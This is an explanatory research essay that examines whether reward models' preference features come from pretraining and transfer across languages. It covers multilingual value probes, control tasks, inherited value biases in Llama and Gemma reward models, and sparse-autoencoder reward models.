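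The translation task in M-RewardBench is better evidence that reward models use more than these cues. The reward model has to pick the better of two translations of the same text, and the labels come from human translators who scored those translations directly. The two translations usually have similar length and the same layout, and neither is likely to contain a refusal or flattery. In the easier pairs, which contrast the best and worst of five translations, four conventional reward models picked the better Chinese translation 94% to 97% of the time and the better German one 82% to 92% of the time. In the harder pairs, they picked the better translation 74% to 82% of the time for Chinese but only 55% to 61% for German. Each figure is based on 100 pairs.

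Length, lists and refusals can't explain the results on the easier pairs. Fluency might, since poor translations often read badly, and the starting model has learned from pretraining which sentences are likely in Chinese. Researchers could test this by pairing a fluent translation that reverses the original's meaning with a clumsy but accurate one, and checking which the reward model scores higher.

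## Probes for moral and safety concepts in several languages

Premise 3 is that the features reward models share across languages represent what people prefer. Researchers can test part of this premise without a reward model by probing a language model's hidden states for related concepts, such as honesty and harm, and comparing them between languages. They have found such concepts in many languages, but it is less clear what the probes detect and how closely that matches preference.

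### From pairs of texts to a concept vector

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, started from pairs of texts, one showing a concept and the other its opposite. They ran both texts through a model and recorded the hidden state of the last token at each layer. The concept vector for a layer is the average difference over the $N$ pairs:

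$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\big).$$

For a new pair, the vector is right if $v \cdot (h^{+} - h^{-})$ is positive.

Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. In one training pair, the honest text is at (3, 1) and the dishonest one at (1, 2), a difference of (2, −1). In another, they are at (2, 4) and (0, 1), a difference of (2, 3). The average difference is the vector (2, 1). In a new pair, the honest text is at (1, 3) and scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5, while the dishonest one is at (0, 4) and scores 2 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4, so the vector correctly ranks the honest text higher.

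A reward model's output vector $w$ scores text in the same way, but here the network stays fixed and $v$ comes from a simple average. The accuracy here is pairwise accuracy with value labels instead of preference labels.

If the Korean versions of the training pairs gave the vector (1, 2), its cosine with the English vector would be 0.8, but it would score the dishonest text in the new pair 8 and the honest text 7. Two languages can therefore have similar vectors that rank some pairs differently.

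### Seven values in 16 languages

Xu and colleagues studied seven concepts, using text pairs from existing English datasets that they translated into 15 other languages with Google Translate. Some of the concepts are narrower than their names suggest. Utilitarianism means picking the more pleasant of two scenarios, and fairness means distinguishing a sentence that defies a stereotype from one that fits it. Deontology pairs contrast a reasonable claim about a duty with an unreasonable one, such as that a bus driver should drive safely versus that the driver should skip passengers when running late.

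The models came from three families. LLaMA2-chat's pretraining text was about 90% English, Qwen-chat's was largely English and Chinese, and BLOOMZ's was about 30% English and more evenly spread across languages. The table gives accuracy in percent for the 7-billion-parameter models, averaged over all 16 languages.

| Concept | LLaMA2-chat | Qwen-chat | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 98.7 | 97.3 | 98.3 |
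| Toxicity | 90.2 | 82.1 | 85.3 |
| Deontology | 82.3 | 81.0 | 82.1 |
| Truthfulness | 79.8 | 77.6 | 79.3 |
| Commonsense morality | 79.0 | 75.6 | 80.0 |
| Utilitarianism | 67.5 | 66.3 | 68.9 |
| Fairness | 66.3 | 69.4 | 70.0 |

Larger models usually did somewhat better, and a small number of training pairs was enough for nearly full accuracy. The averages hide large differences between languages, for example in the deontology results.

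| Language | LLaMA2-chat | Qwen-chat | BLOOMZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.5 | 97.0 | 91.5 |
| Chinese | 91.0 | 93.5 | 88.7 |
| Spanish | 91.7 | 89.7 | 92.0 |
| Korean | 82.7 | 77.4 | 69.8 |
| Tamil | 64.8 | 69.1 | 84.4 |
| Swahili | 69.1 | 70.9 | 81.4 |
| Chichewa | 65.1 | 66.1 | 73.4 |

LLaMA2's pretraining text included Korean but not Tamil, and BLOOMZ's included Tamil but not Korean. Excluding harmfulness, where nearly every score is close to 100%, LLaMA2-chat averages 79% in Korean and 63% in Tamil, while BLOOMZ averages 68% in Korean and 79% in Tamil. This reversal is good evidence that the vectors depend on the model's knowledge of the language. If they picked up only text length or punctuation, both models should have scored higher in the same languages.

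Vectors for the same concept were also similar between some languages. In the three 7B models, the English and French vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.95, compared with 0.44 to 0.54 for different concepts. This similarity peaked in the middle layers, as it does for the word concepts that researchers have patched between languages.

In LLaMA2-chat-7B, vectors from non-English languages resembled one another more than they resembled the English ones, though the French, Spanish, Portuguese and Catalan vectors were fairly close to English. In BLOOMZ-7B1, the outliers were Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, the four languages with the least pretraining text. Related languages among these four still resembled each other, Tamil with Telugu and Swahili with Chichewa. When Xu and colleagues grouped languages by amount of pretraining text, the correlation between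 relatedness and vector similarity ranged from 0.36 to 0.78. A concept entirely independent of language wouldn't show that pattern. Wu's team found that relatedness had no such effect on reward transfer, but they compared only six languages.

To measure transfer, Xu and colleagues tested one language's vector on another language's test pairs and counted the transfer as successful if the vector did at least as well as the second language's own. Among eight languages that both LLaMA2 and BLOOMZ were trained on, transfer into English never succeeded in LLaMA2-chat at any size but always succeeded in BLOOMZ-7B1. In LLaMA2-chat and Qwen-chat, transfer ran mostly from languages with a lot of training text to languages with little.

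This one-way pattern could arise even if the languages share the same concepts, because the English vector may be less noisy. A Korean vector that scores just one point below the English one on English pairs counts as a failure. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, transfer succeeded about 55% of the time when the source language had the higher native accuracy and 6% of the time when it had the lower. For BLOOMZ-7B1, the figures were 68% and 33%. Xu and colleagues also found that adding English vectors to LLaMA2-chat's hidden states changed its behaviour in other languages nearly as reliably as adding each language's own vectors, so these directions have some causal effect.

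### What else separates the texts in a pair

The two texts in a pair may differ in more than the value being tested. In one harmfulness example, the harmful text asks for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, while the harmless one asks how to tell whether a customer segment is well segmented. A vector could separate them by topic or by whether the text is a command or a question. LLaMA2-chat-7B ranked 94.2% of the harmfulness pairs correctly in Chichewa, which is not on the published list of languages in its pretraining text, so the vector seems likely to rely on a shallow cue. The texts in the morality pairs are more alike, as in "I exposed the truth" and "I covered up the truth" about the same employee. The same model ranked only 58.1% of those pairs correctly in Chichewa.

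Such cues can also inflate the similarity between languages. The English and French vectors come from the same pairs in translation, so if the harmful texts are mostly commands, both vectors include that difference. Building the English vector from one dataset and the French vector from another would be a stricter test.

Translation errors are probably a smaller problem. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) uses a professional translation of TruthfulQA (one of the datasets that Xu and colleagues used) into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque, and reports that good machine translation is adequate for testing truthfulness. But it evaluates models' answers, not their hidden states. Even a perfect translation would carry over the English labels.

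Xu and colleagues also report the accuracy of the best layer, which slightly inflates weak results. On the 398 deontology test pairs, a vector with no predictive value would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and the best of 32 independent tries would average about 55%. Scores of 80% or 90% are well above that level, but LLaMA2-chat's 59.0% in Telugu is only about 4 points above it.

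A probe can also reach high accuracy at a layer for the wrong reason. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), a probe trained on simple factual statements separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probe at layers 4 to 10 labeled almost all the true ones false and the false ones true. In the middle layers, it classified both kinds of statement well. Translation normally preserves negations and sentence patterns, so translated test pairs wouldn't expose this failure.

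### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed because it has learned the task itself, with little help from the representation. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For a probe that labels parts of speech, their control task gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label, so "dog" might be labelled a verb wherever it appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

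On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's higher score on the random labels shows that it could have memorised more of the real ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels comes from the probe alone, after a probe that other tests had favoured scored 74.5% on them.

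Concept vectors can memorise little. If someone chose at random which text in each pair counted as positive, most of the differences would cancel, and accuracy on new pairs would stay near 50%. Concept vectors should therefore pass an ordinary control task easily, but passing it is weak evidence of which feature they use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining models, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation encodes the property. That inference is too strong when another cue accompanies the property. If sentence length differed between the positive and negative texts, a probe that used only length would also be more accurate on the real labels than on random ones.

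A better control tests whether a probe relies on a specific suspected cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning would help a model answer directly. Earlier states helped more often, so a probe might have relied only on a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control, so they could distinguish states that could not be told apart by position alone. Researchers could test a value probe similarly by grouping texts by topic and sentence form, then shuffling the value labels within each group.

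Even a probe that passes such a test shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses it.

### Moral concepts before tuning

All three model families that Xu and colleagues studied had been instruction-tuned, and LLaMA2-chat had also been trained on human preferences. Preference labels could therefore have influenced its harmfulness vector, which makes that vector poor evidence for premise 4.

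Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, used only base models, which had not been fine-tuned, and paired each moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, syntax and topic. The sentences covered six areas from a psychological theory of morality: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The probe directions for the six areas were distinct, but their average cosine similarity was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of nonmoral concepts.

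If each direction is the sum of a common part and a separate part at right angles to it, in the same proportions for every direction, then the cosine between two directions equals the common part's share of the squared length. On this assumption, about a quarter of each moral direction's squared length is common to all six. The common part is unlikely to represent goodness, because the probes separated moral sentences from neutral ones rather than good acts from bad ones. It may only mark emotionally charged text, which Reblitz-Richardson does not rule out. The exact angles are also uncertain, because each probe had 2,049 parameters and only 64 training texts.

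By the same arithmetic, roughly half of each of Xu's vectors is common to the different concepts. Those pairs mostly contrast good with bad, so the common part could be a general feature for goodness, which would support premise 3. But it could equally be a feature for sentiment, and we can't tell which without nonmoral concepts for comparison.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared base and tuned versions of seven models. They built vectors for five of the moral areas from short scenarios and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. Every base model separated posts in all five areas better than chance, though the margin may be small. The smallest lower bound they report for the AUC is 0.55, meaning a post about the value would outscore a comparison post 55% of the time.

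Tuning then strengthened the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B but weakened it for all five areas in Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the vectors to the hidden states shifted the models' answers to a moral questionnaire as expected in 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral area, so the models can use these directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) similarly found that tuning moved flattering lies further from other kinds of falsehood in the hidden states. Pretraining evidently teaches some moral distinctions, but we can't reliably infer how a base model arranges them from a tuned one. The two studies of base models used only English moral texts, so they don't show whether base models use the same directions across languages.

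### Starting from other languages

Most multilingual probes begin with English text, but Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) began with Chinese in *Same Values, Different Languages?* They had a language model write dilemmas in Chinese from news topics, each offering one choice that upholds a Chinese social value, such as harmony or integrity, and one that sacrifices it. Reviewers filtered the dilemmas and checked translations into five languages. Vectors from the Chinese versions increased four tuned models' support for the value in all five languages, so English isn't the only workable source.

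Support still varied with the language of the question. Before steering, Mistral-7B scored 63.6 in Chinese and 88.1 in English on the same dilemmas. The score measures agreement with the choice that upholds the value, so a steering vector that made the model more agreeable in general would also raise it. Steering also improved open-ended answers on a separate Chinese safety test, which is some evidence against that explanation.

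Emotion transfers between languages in a similar way. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) steered three models' internal representations of emotion in several languages, typically with more than 85% accuracy, though some emotions were harder to steer in Hindi. If warmth is this easy to steer across languages, researchers who build a multilingual probe for good answers have to rule out that it is detecting warmth instead.

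Harm did not transfer well to languages with little text. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful prompts and also rewrote them to suit local culture. For each language $L$, the team subtracted the average hidden state for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a difference $d_L$. They then measured how much of the English difference it retained:

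$$\frac{d_{\text{English}} \cdot d_L}{d_{\text{English}} \cdot d_{\text{English}}}.$$

Two identical differences would give 100%, and two at right angles would give 0%. At layer 16, with the literal translations, 11 of 12 combinations of language and model retained less than 10%, and six of those were negative. The exception, Swahili in Llama, retained 27%.

Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models represent the harmful content but don't connect it to their safety mechanisms. Their main evidence is that literal and localised prompts gave nearly identical differences, with cosines of 0.95 or more. But both differences use the same safe prompts as a baseline, so anything else that set the harmful prompts apart, such as their topic, would also make the differences similar. Another possibility is that the models process these languages poorly. Either way, the close match that Xu's team found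 between English and French doesn't extend to every language.

### Values as ingredients of preference

A preference label records a choice between two whole answers, and that choice often has little to do with moral values. Suppose two answers explain how to replace a leaking tap, and one doesn't mention turning off the water. Neither is toxic, unfair or untrue, but most people would prefer the complete one. Values and preferences can also conflict. When native speakers checked M-RewardBench, some preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal.

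Of the seven concepts in the 2024 study, utilitarianism is perhaps the closest to a general preference, since its labels mark which of two scenarios is more pleasant. It was also one of the hardest to recognise, with an accuracy of 77.3% in English for LLaMA2-chat-7B, compared with 100% for harmfulness. The frozen chat model in Yang's experiment reached only 63.8% on preference pairs. This comparison is loose because preference labels are noisier than value labels and the models differ, but it fits the account in which preference is a learned weighting of concepts that include harmfulness and honesty.

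*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested models in six languages, partly against judgments collected from people in their own languages. The models' verdicts shifted with the language, but the moral abstractions they applied stayed largely the same. Models that used the same moral concepts in every language but weighted them differently would produce this result. Stronger models also vary between languages. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy in judging values differed by up to 26 points between languages when its prompt gave only definitions. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a detailed rubric narrowed the range from 16 to 11 points, which suggests that part of the variation came from how the model applied the concepts.

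Probing directly for preference would not settle the question, because a weighted sum of directions is itself a direction. Suppose that the first number in the earlier two-dimensional example measures correctness and the second politeness. If preferred answers score higher than rejected ones by an average of 2 units of correctness and 1 of politeness, the recipe gives the vector (2, 1), which scores every answer by $2c + p$. A researcher would find this "preference direction" in an untuned model, perhaps in Korean as well as English, even if the model had never combined the two features, because the researcher combines them by averaging the differences between answers labeled preferred and rejected.

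We could learn more from a causal test. If an untuned model uses the combination to predict how people react, moving its hidden state along (2, 1) should make a reply such as "thanks, that worked" more probable. Moving it along (1, −2) adds one unit of correctness and removes two of politeness, which leaves $2c + p$ unchanged, so the probability of thanks should stay about the same. If that probability changed a lot, the model would be weighting correctness and politeness in a different proportion from the labels.

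## Whether preferences come from pretraining or from the labels

Premise 4 is that the features behind a reward model's score were in the starting model before preference training. A transfer experiment can support this only if the starting model had no earlier preference training, and the main experiments differ a good deal on this.

### What the starting models had already learned

Hong and colleagues started from chat models that Meta and Alibaba had already tuned, possibly with Korean preference labels. The paper doesn't report which data the companies used. Even if all the earlier labels were English, a preference concept in these models could come from those labels instead of pretraining.

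Wu and colleagues started from models with less prior training. For summarisation, they trained mT5-XL to imitate existing summaries of news stories and how-to articles. These summaries hadn't been chosen over alternatives, so the model's first preference data were the ratings used to train the reward model. They also seem to have tuned on one language at a time, because the paper describes pooling German and English examples only for the bilingual reward model. The English reward model had therefore probably learned about Turkish only from pretraining.

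The dialogue experiments separate the effects of pretraining and the labels less clearly, because the starting model had already been trained to imitate the reply people preferred in each pair. That training made such replies more probable, but it didn't include the rejected replies.

The summarisation results are therefore the better evidence about pretraining. They suggest that mT5-XL could represent Turkish and English summaries in a partly shared way before any training on preference labels. They don't show that the model had a feature for summary quality.

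### Freedom and love

A different approach is to compare reward models trained on similar labels but from different starting models. If the labels alone determined a reward model's preferences, the starting model would make little difference.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues compared ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma 2. The models scored single words as answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", half about the best thing and half about the worst. The words came from dictionaries psychologists use to classify text. One covers agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends").

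When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question was about the worst thing. It would not have reversed if the models favored certain words whatever the question, so the scores seem to reflect something about what is good.

The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If both groups followed bell curves, a random value from the higher group would exceed a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time. Llama-based models also favored agency only relative to Gemma-based ones. In a search over the shared vocabulary, the ten highest-scoring tokens for Llama-based models included an average of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, compared with five and zero for Gemma-based models.

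A second dictionary, covering five moral areas, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher whether the question asked for the best thing or the worst. Those differences could therefore reflect either a value or a general tendency to rank those words higher.

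The ten models also differ in their preference labels, which could explain part of the gap. However, one developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based model on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom".

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in the language models. They measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers. Llama favoured agency and Gemma favoured communion, and the pattern again reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. Both the chat versions and the versions with only pretraining showed this pattern, so it predates any preference labels.

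### Turning two language models into a reward

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward, using a result from reinforcement learning. The usual objective rewards high scores and penalises drift from the original model $\pi_0$. The model that maximises it is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

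$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the log-ratio alone determines the ranking. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used this relation to derive DPO, the method that Li's team used against toxic text. But the formula applies even if neither model was trained from the other. One can treat Llama as if it were Gemma after reinforcement learning and ask which reward would have produced it.

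Suppose Gemma answers "Love" 60% of the time and "Freedom" 2%, while Llama answers "Love" 15% of the time and "Freedom" 20%. With $\beta = 1$, the implicit reward is $\log(0.15/0.60) \approx -1.39$ for "Love" and $\log(0.20/0.02) \approx 2.30$ for "Freedom". A junk token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion would get 6.9 and beat both, although neither model would ever write it. To prevent this, Christian and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

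$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability and $q$ is Llama's. In the example, "Love" now scores −0.52, "Freedom" 0.25 and the junk token almost exactly 0.

They tested the method on a copy of Gemma that they had trained to answer with ten words about authority, and the weighted score recovered all ten. For the small chat versions of Gemma and Llama, the weighted score ranked "Freedom" first among 85,517 shared tokens and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

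All the questions were in English, so the study doesn't show whether these leanings are the same across languages. The fifteen tokens that leaned most towards Gemma in the first comparison included the Chinese character for love, which hints that the leanings might carry over, though the character's score was close to zero. Asking the same questions in Korean would test this. If Llama-based reward models again favoured freedom and Gemma-based ones love, each family's leaning would be fairly independent of language but not shared by language models in general.

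An implicit reward can reveal only how two models differ. Suppose each model's log-probability for an answer is the sum of a part $g$ that both share and a part of its own, $a_1$ or $a_2$. Subtracting gives

$$(g + a_2) - (g + a_1) = a_2 - a_1,$$

and the shared part disappears. Llama and Gemma could both have learned that love and freedom are good and torture is bad, and this score would not detect it. So the results count against the idea that starting models contain one complete human preference concept. They leave room for a common core with different trade-offs around it.

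### Training both families on the same labels

Christian and colleagues tested whether labels can remove the difference by training their own reward models from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Each pair of runs used the same labels and settings. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever.

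With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four saved copies, or about 64,000 pairs. The remaining gap then stayed stable. The labels still moved the two models towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

They also trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the labels made little difference, but more labels helped, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to reduce the gap between Llama and Gemma. Qwen's reward models leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, and their gap with Llama's persisted at the largest amount of data.

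Two reward models from Yang's team, one based on Llama and the other on Gemma, still had a large gap between them after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Yang's method keeps the hidden states useful for generating text, which may also preserve the starting model's preferences. However, nobody has isolated that effect, and the comparison covers only two models.

A reward model's output vector $w$ normally starts as random numbers, so any lean the model inherits probably comes from the arrangement of the hidden states. If "Freedom" lies closer to generally good answers in Llama than in Gemma, the same labels will raise its score more in Llama. Few preference pairs involve a choice between freedom and love, so the training data would do little to correct this. Two reward models could therefore agree on most labelled pairs and still disagree on subjects that the labels rarely cover.

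These runs have two limitations as evidence about pretraining. Both starting models were chat models, so some of the gap could come from Meta's and Google's own tuning, even though the pretrained versions differ in the same direction. The runs also trained only small adapters, and training all the weights might overwrite more of what the starting model had learned. Repeating the runs from the pretrained versions and training all the weights would address both limitations.

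Reward models clearly have some value-laden features before they are trained on preference labels, as premise 4 requires. But what they inherit varies with the starting model, even when the preference data are identical. Premise 4 is therefore more plausible for value-laden features in general than for a finished judgment of what people prefer.

### From no labels to eighty thousand

If pretraining supplied a finished judgment, a reward model should need very few labels, or none. The simplest reward without labels is the probability that a pretrained model gives a response. *L3Ms* (2024) uses this as a starting point, with the score

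$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y\mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. Without the division, long answers would lose simply because every token adds a negative number. Apart from a constant, this is the implicit reward per token relative to a model that gives every token the same probability.

Such a score measures how expected a response is, so a common misconception can score higher than a true but unfamiliar answer. *L3Ms* trains the scores further on 161,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers. Prompting an untuned model to choose between responses isn't much better, since the untuned Gemma's accuracy on Reddit answers was near chance.

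*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that pretrained models already have much of the competence that tuning seems to add. Given enough attempts, they can solve at least as many problems as their tuned versions, and tuning mostly changes the style of their output. But by this measure, a model has solved a problem even if only one of its hundred attempts is right. A reward model needs a different ability, which is to identify the right attempt.

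Researchers can use labels to test how much information about preferences a frozen language model already contains. In *SparseRM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) kept Gemma-2-9B-it frozen and trained a small output on 1,000 labelled pairs to score responses. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable meaning. They kept the 128 directions that were active more often for preferred responses and the 128 that were active more often for dispreferred ones. The output computed a score from the hidden state's projection onto each of these 256 directions.

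The next table gives pairwise accuracy in percent on held-out pairs. The red-teaming data come from attempts to provoke harmful answers.

| Input to the small output | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

A thousand labels were enough for high accuracy, so the frozen model must have contained most of the relevant information. But random directions did nearly as well as the chosen ones. The difference between safe and harmful answers must therefore be large enough to show up in almost any sample of directions. This makes the accuracies weak evidence that the chosen directions are preference concepts.

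The labels also covered only safety and truthfulness. Yang's frozen chat model did far worse on general preferences, even with 400 times as many labels, though it was also much smaller and the two teams used different layers.

Gemma-2-9B-it is a chat model too, so Google could have taught it to separate safe from harmful answers after pretraining. For two other chat models, Liu and colleagues used dictionaries of directions learned from the pretrained versions, and the method still worked well, which suggests some continuity between the pretrained and chat versions. But random directions work almost as well, so the result is little evidence of which concepts came from pretraining.

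Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a related model called SARM. They learned a dictionary from the middle layer of a Llama model, discarded all later layers and computed the reward as a weighted sum of the dictionary's features:

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is. They kept the dictionary fixed but trained the layers below it, along with the weights, on Skywork's set of about 80,000 pairs. SARM therefore does more than read features from a frozen model.

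The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its score fell to 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the learned dictionary. The learned features helped, but most of the model's advantage over guessing remained without them.

Its depth mattered more. In a smaller version built on a 28-layer Llama model, the score was 36.2 with features from layer 7, 53.6 with layer 10 and 62.5 with layer 14. Using later layers added less than two points. This is encouraging for premise 2, because representations of different languages are most alike in the middle layers, and a reward computed there is nearly as accurate. It doesn't show that an ordinary reward model evaluates answers that early, because training may have moved the evaluation into the remaining layers.

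SARM's weights also show what a reward model adds up, which is rarely visible. GPT-4o described the features after reading texts that activated them. Features for calculations and ethical considerations have positive weights, and features for insults and harmful advice have negative ones. The ten published weights are between 0.00035 and 0.00089 in absolute value, so none of the ten dominates. This looks like learned weighting, though Zhang and colleagues chose the examples and could have left out a more important feature.

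The SARM feature described as covering ethical considerations is also active on a stock closing line that invites further questions. The one for calculations is active on boxed final answers, the format that marks the better response in RewardBench's maths pairs. SARM may therefore be rewarding stock phrases and formatting as well as ethical content and calculations.

### What a small number of labels can show

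It is tempting to conclude from SparseRM's 1,000 labels that the preference was already there and only needed selecting. But a few labels are also enough to weigh a few strong features. In the earlier example, people picked the correct response 88% of the time and the polite one 73% of the time, which gave a score of $2c + p$. Suppose training uses 100 pairs that differ only in correctness and 100 that differ only in politeness. The standard error of a fitted weight is about

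$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,P(1-P)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs and $P$ is the probability of the more common choice. That gives 0.31 for correctness and 0.23 for politeness, so the fitted weights would usually be close to 2 and 1.

Ranking the answers correctly takes even less precision. With two yes-or-no features, any positive weights put the four kinds of answer in the right order as long as correctness has a larger weight than politeness. Two hundred labels would be enough to produce that order more than 99% of the time, even if the model had no ready-made concept of a good answer.

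Wu and colleagues provide the most relevant figures for premise 4, because mT5-XL had no earlier preference training. About 8,000 ratings in most languages, and 14,000 in English, brought the summarisation reward models close to the level at which human raters agree with each other. Pretraining must have supplied a great deal for so few ratings to be enough. But raters agree only moderately about summaries, so a model could reach this level with a few strong features, such as whether the summary is fluent and on topic.

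Label counts can also be misleading when the labels come from a model. Hong and colleagues note that their 3-billion-parameter reward models, trained on 86,000 pairs, perform on a par with ArmoRM, which had more than 550,000 training examples. But ArmoRM had labelled more than half of the pool from which the 86,000 pairs came, so the smaller set passed on some of what ArmoRM had learned from its own training examples.

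Comparing people's choices with randomly weighted rules, the control suggested earlier, would be more informative than the raw count. One could build such rules from SparseRM's frozen features, add enough errors to their outputs to make them as hard to predict as people's choices, and test whether people's choices still took fewer labels to learn.

Such a test should start from a pretrained model with no chat tuning. Its labels should also cover ordinary helpfulness, because safety is so easy to read that even random directions suffice. Training on English pairs and testing on Korean ones would then show whether any head start for human preferences carries over to another language.
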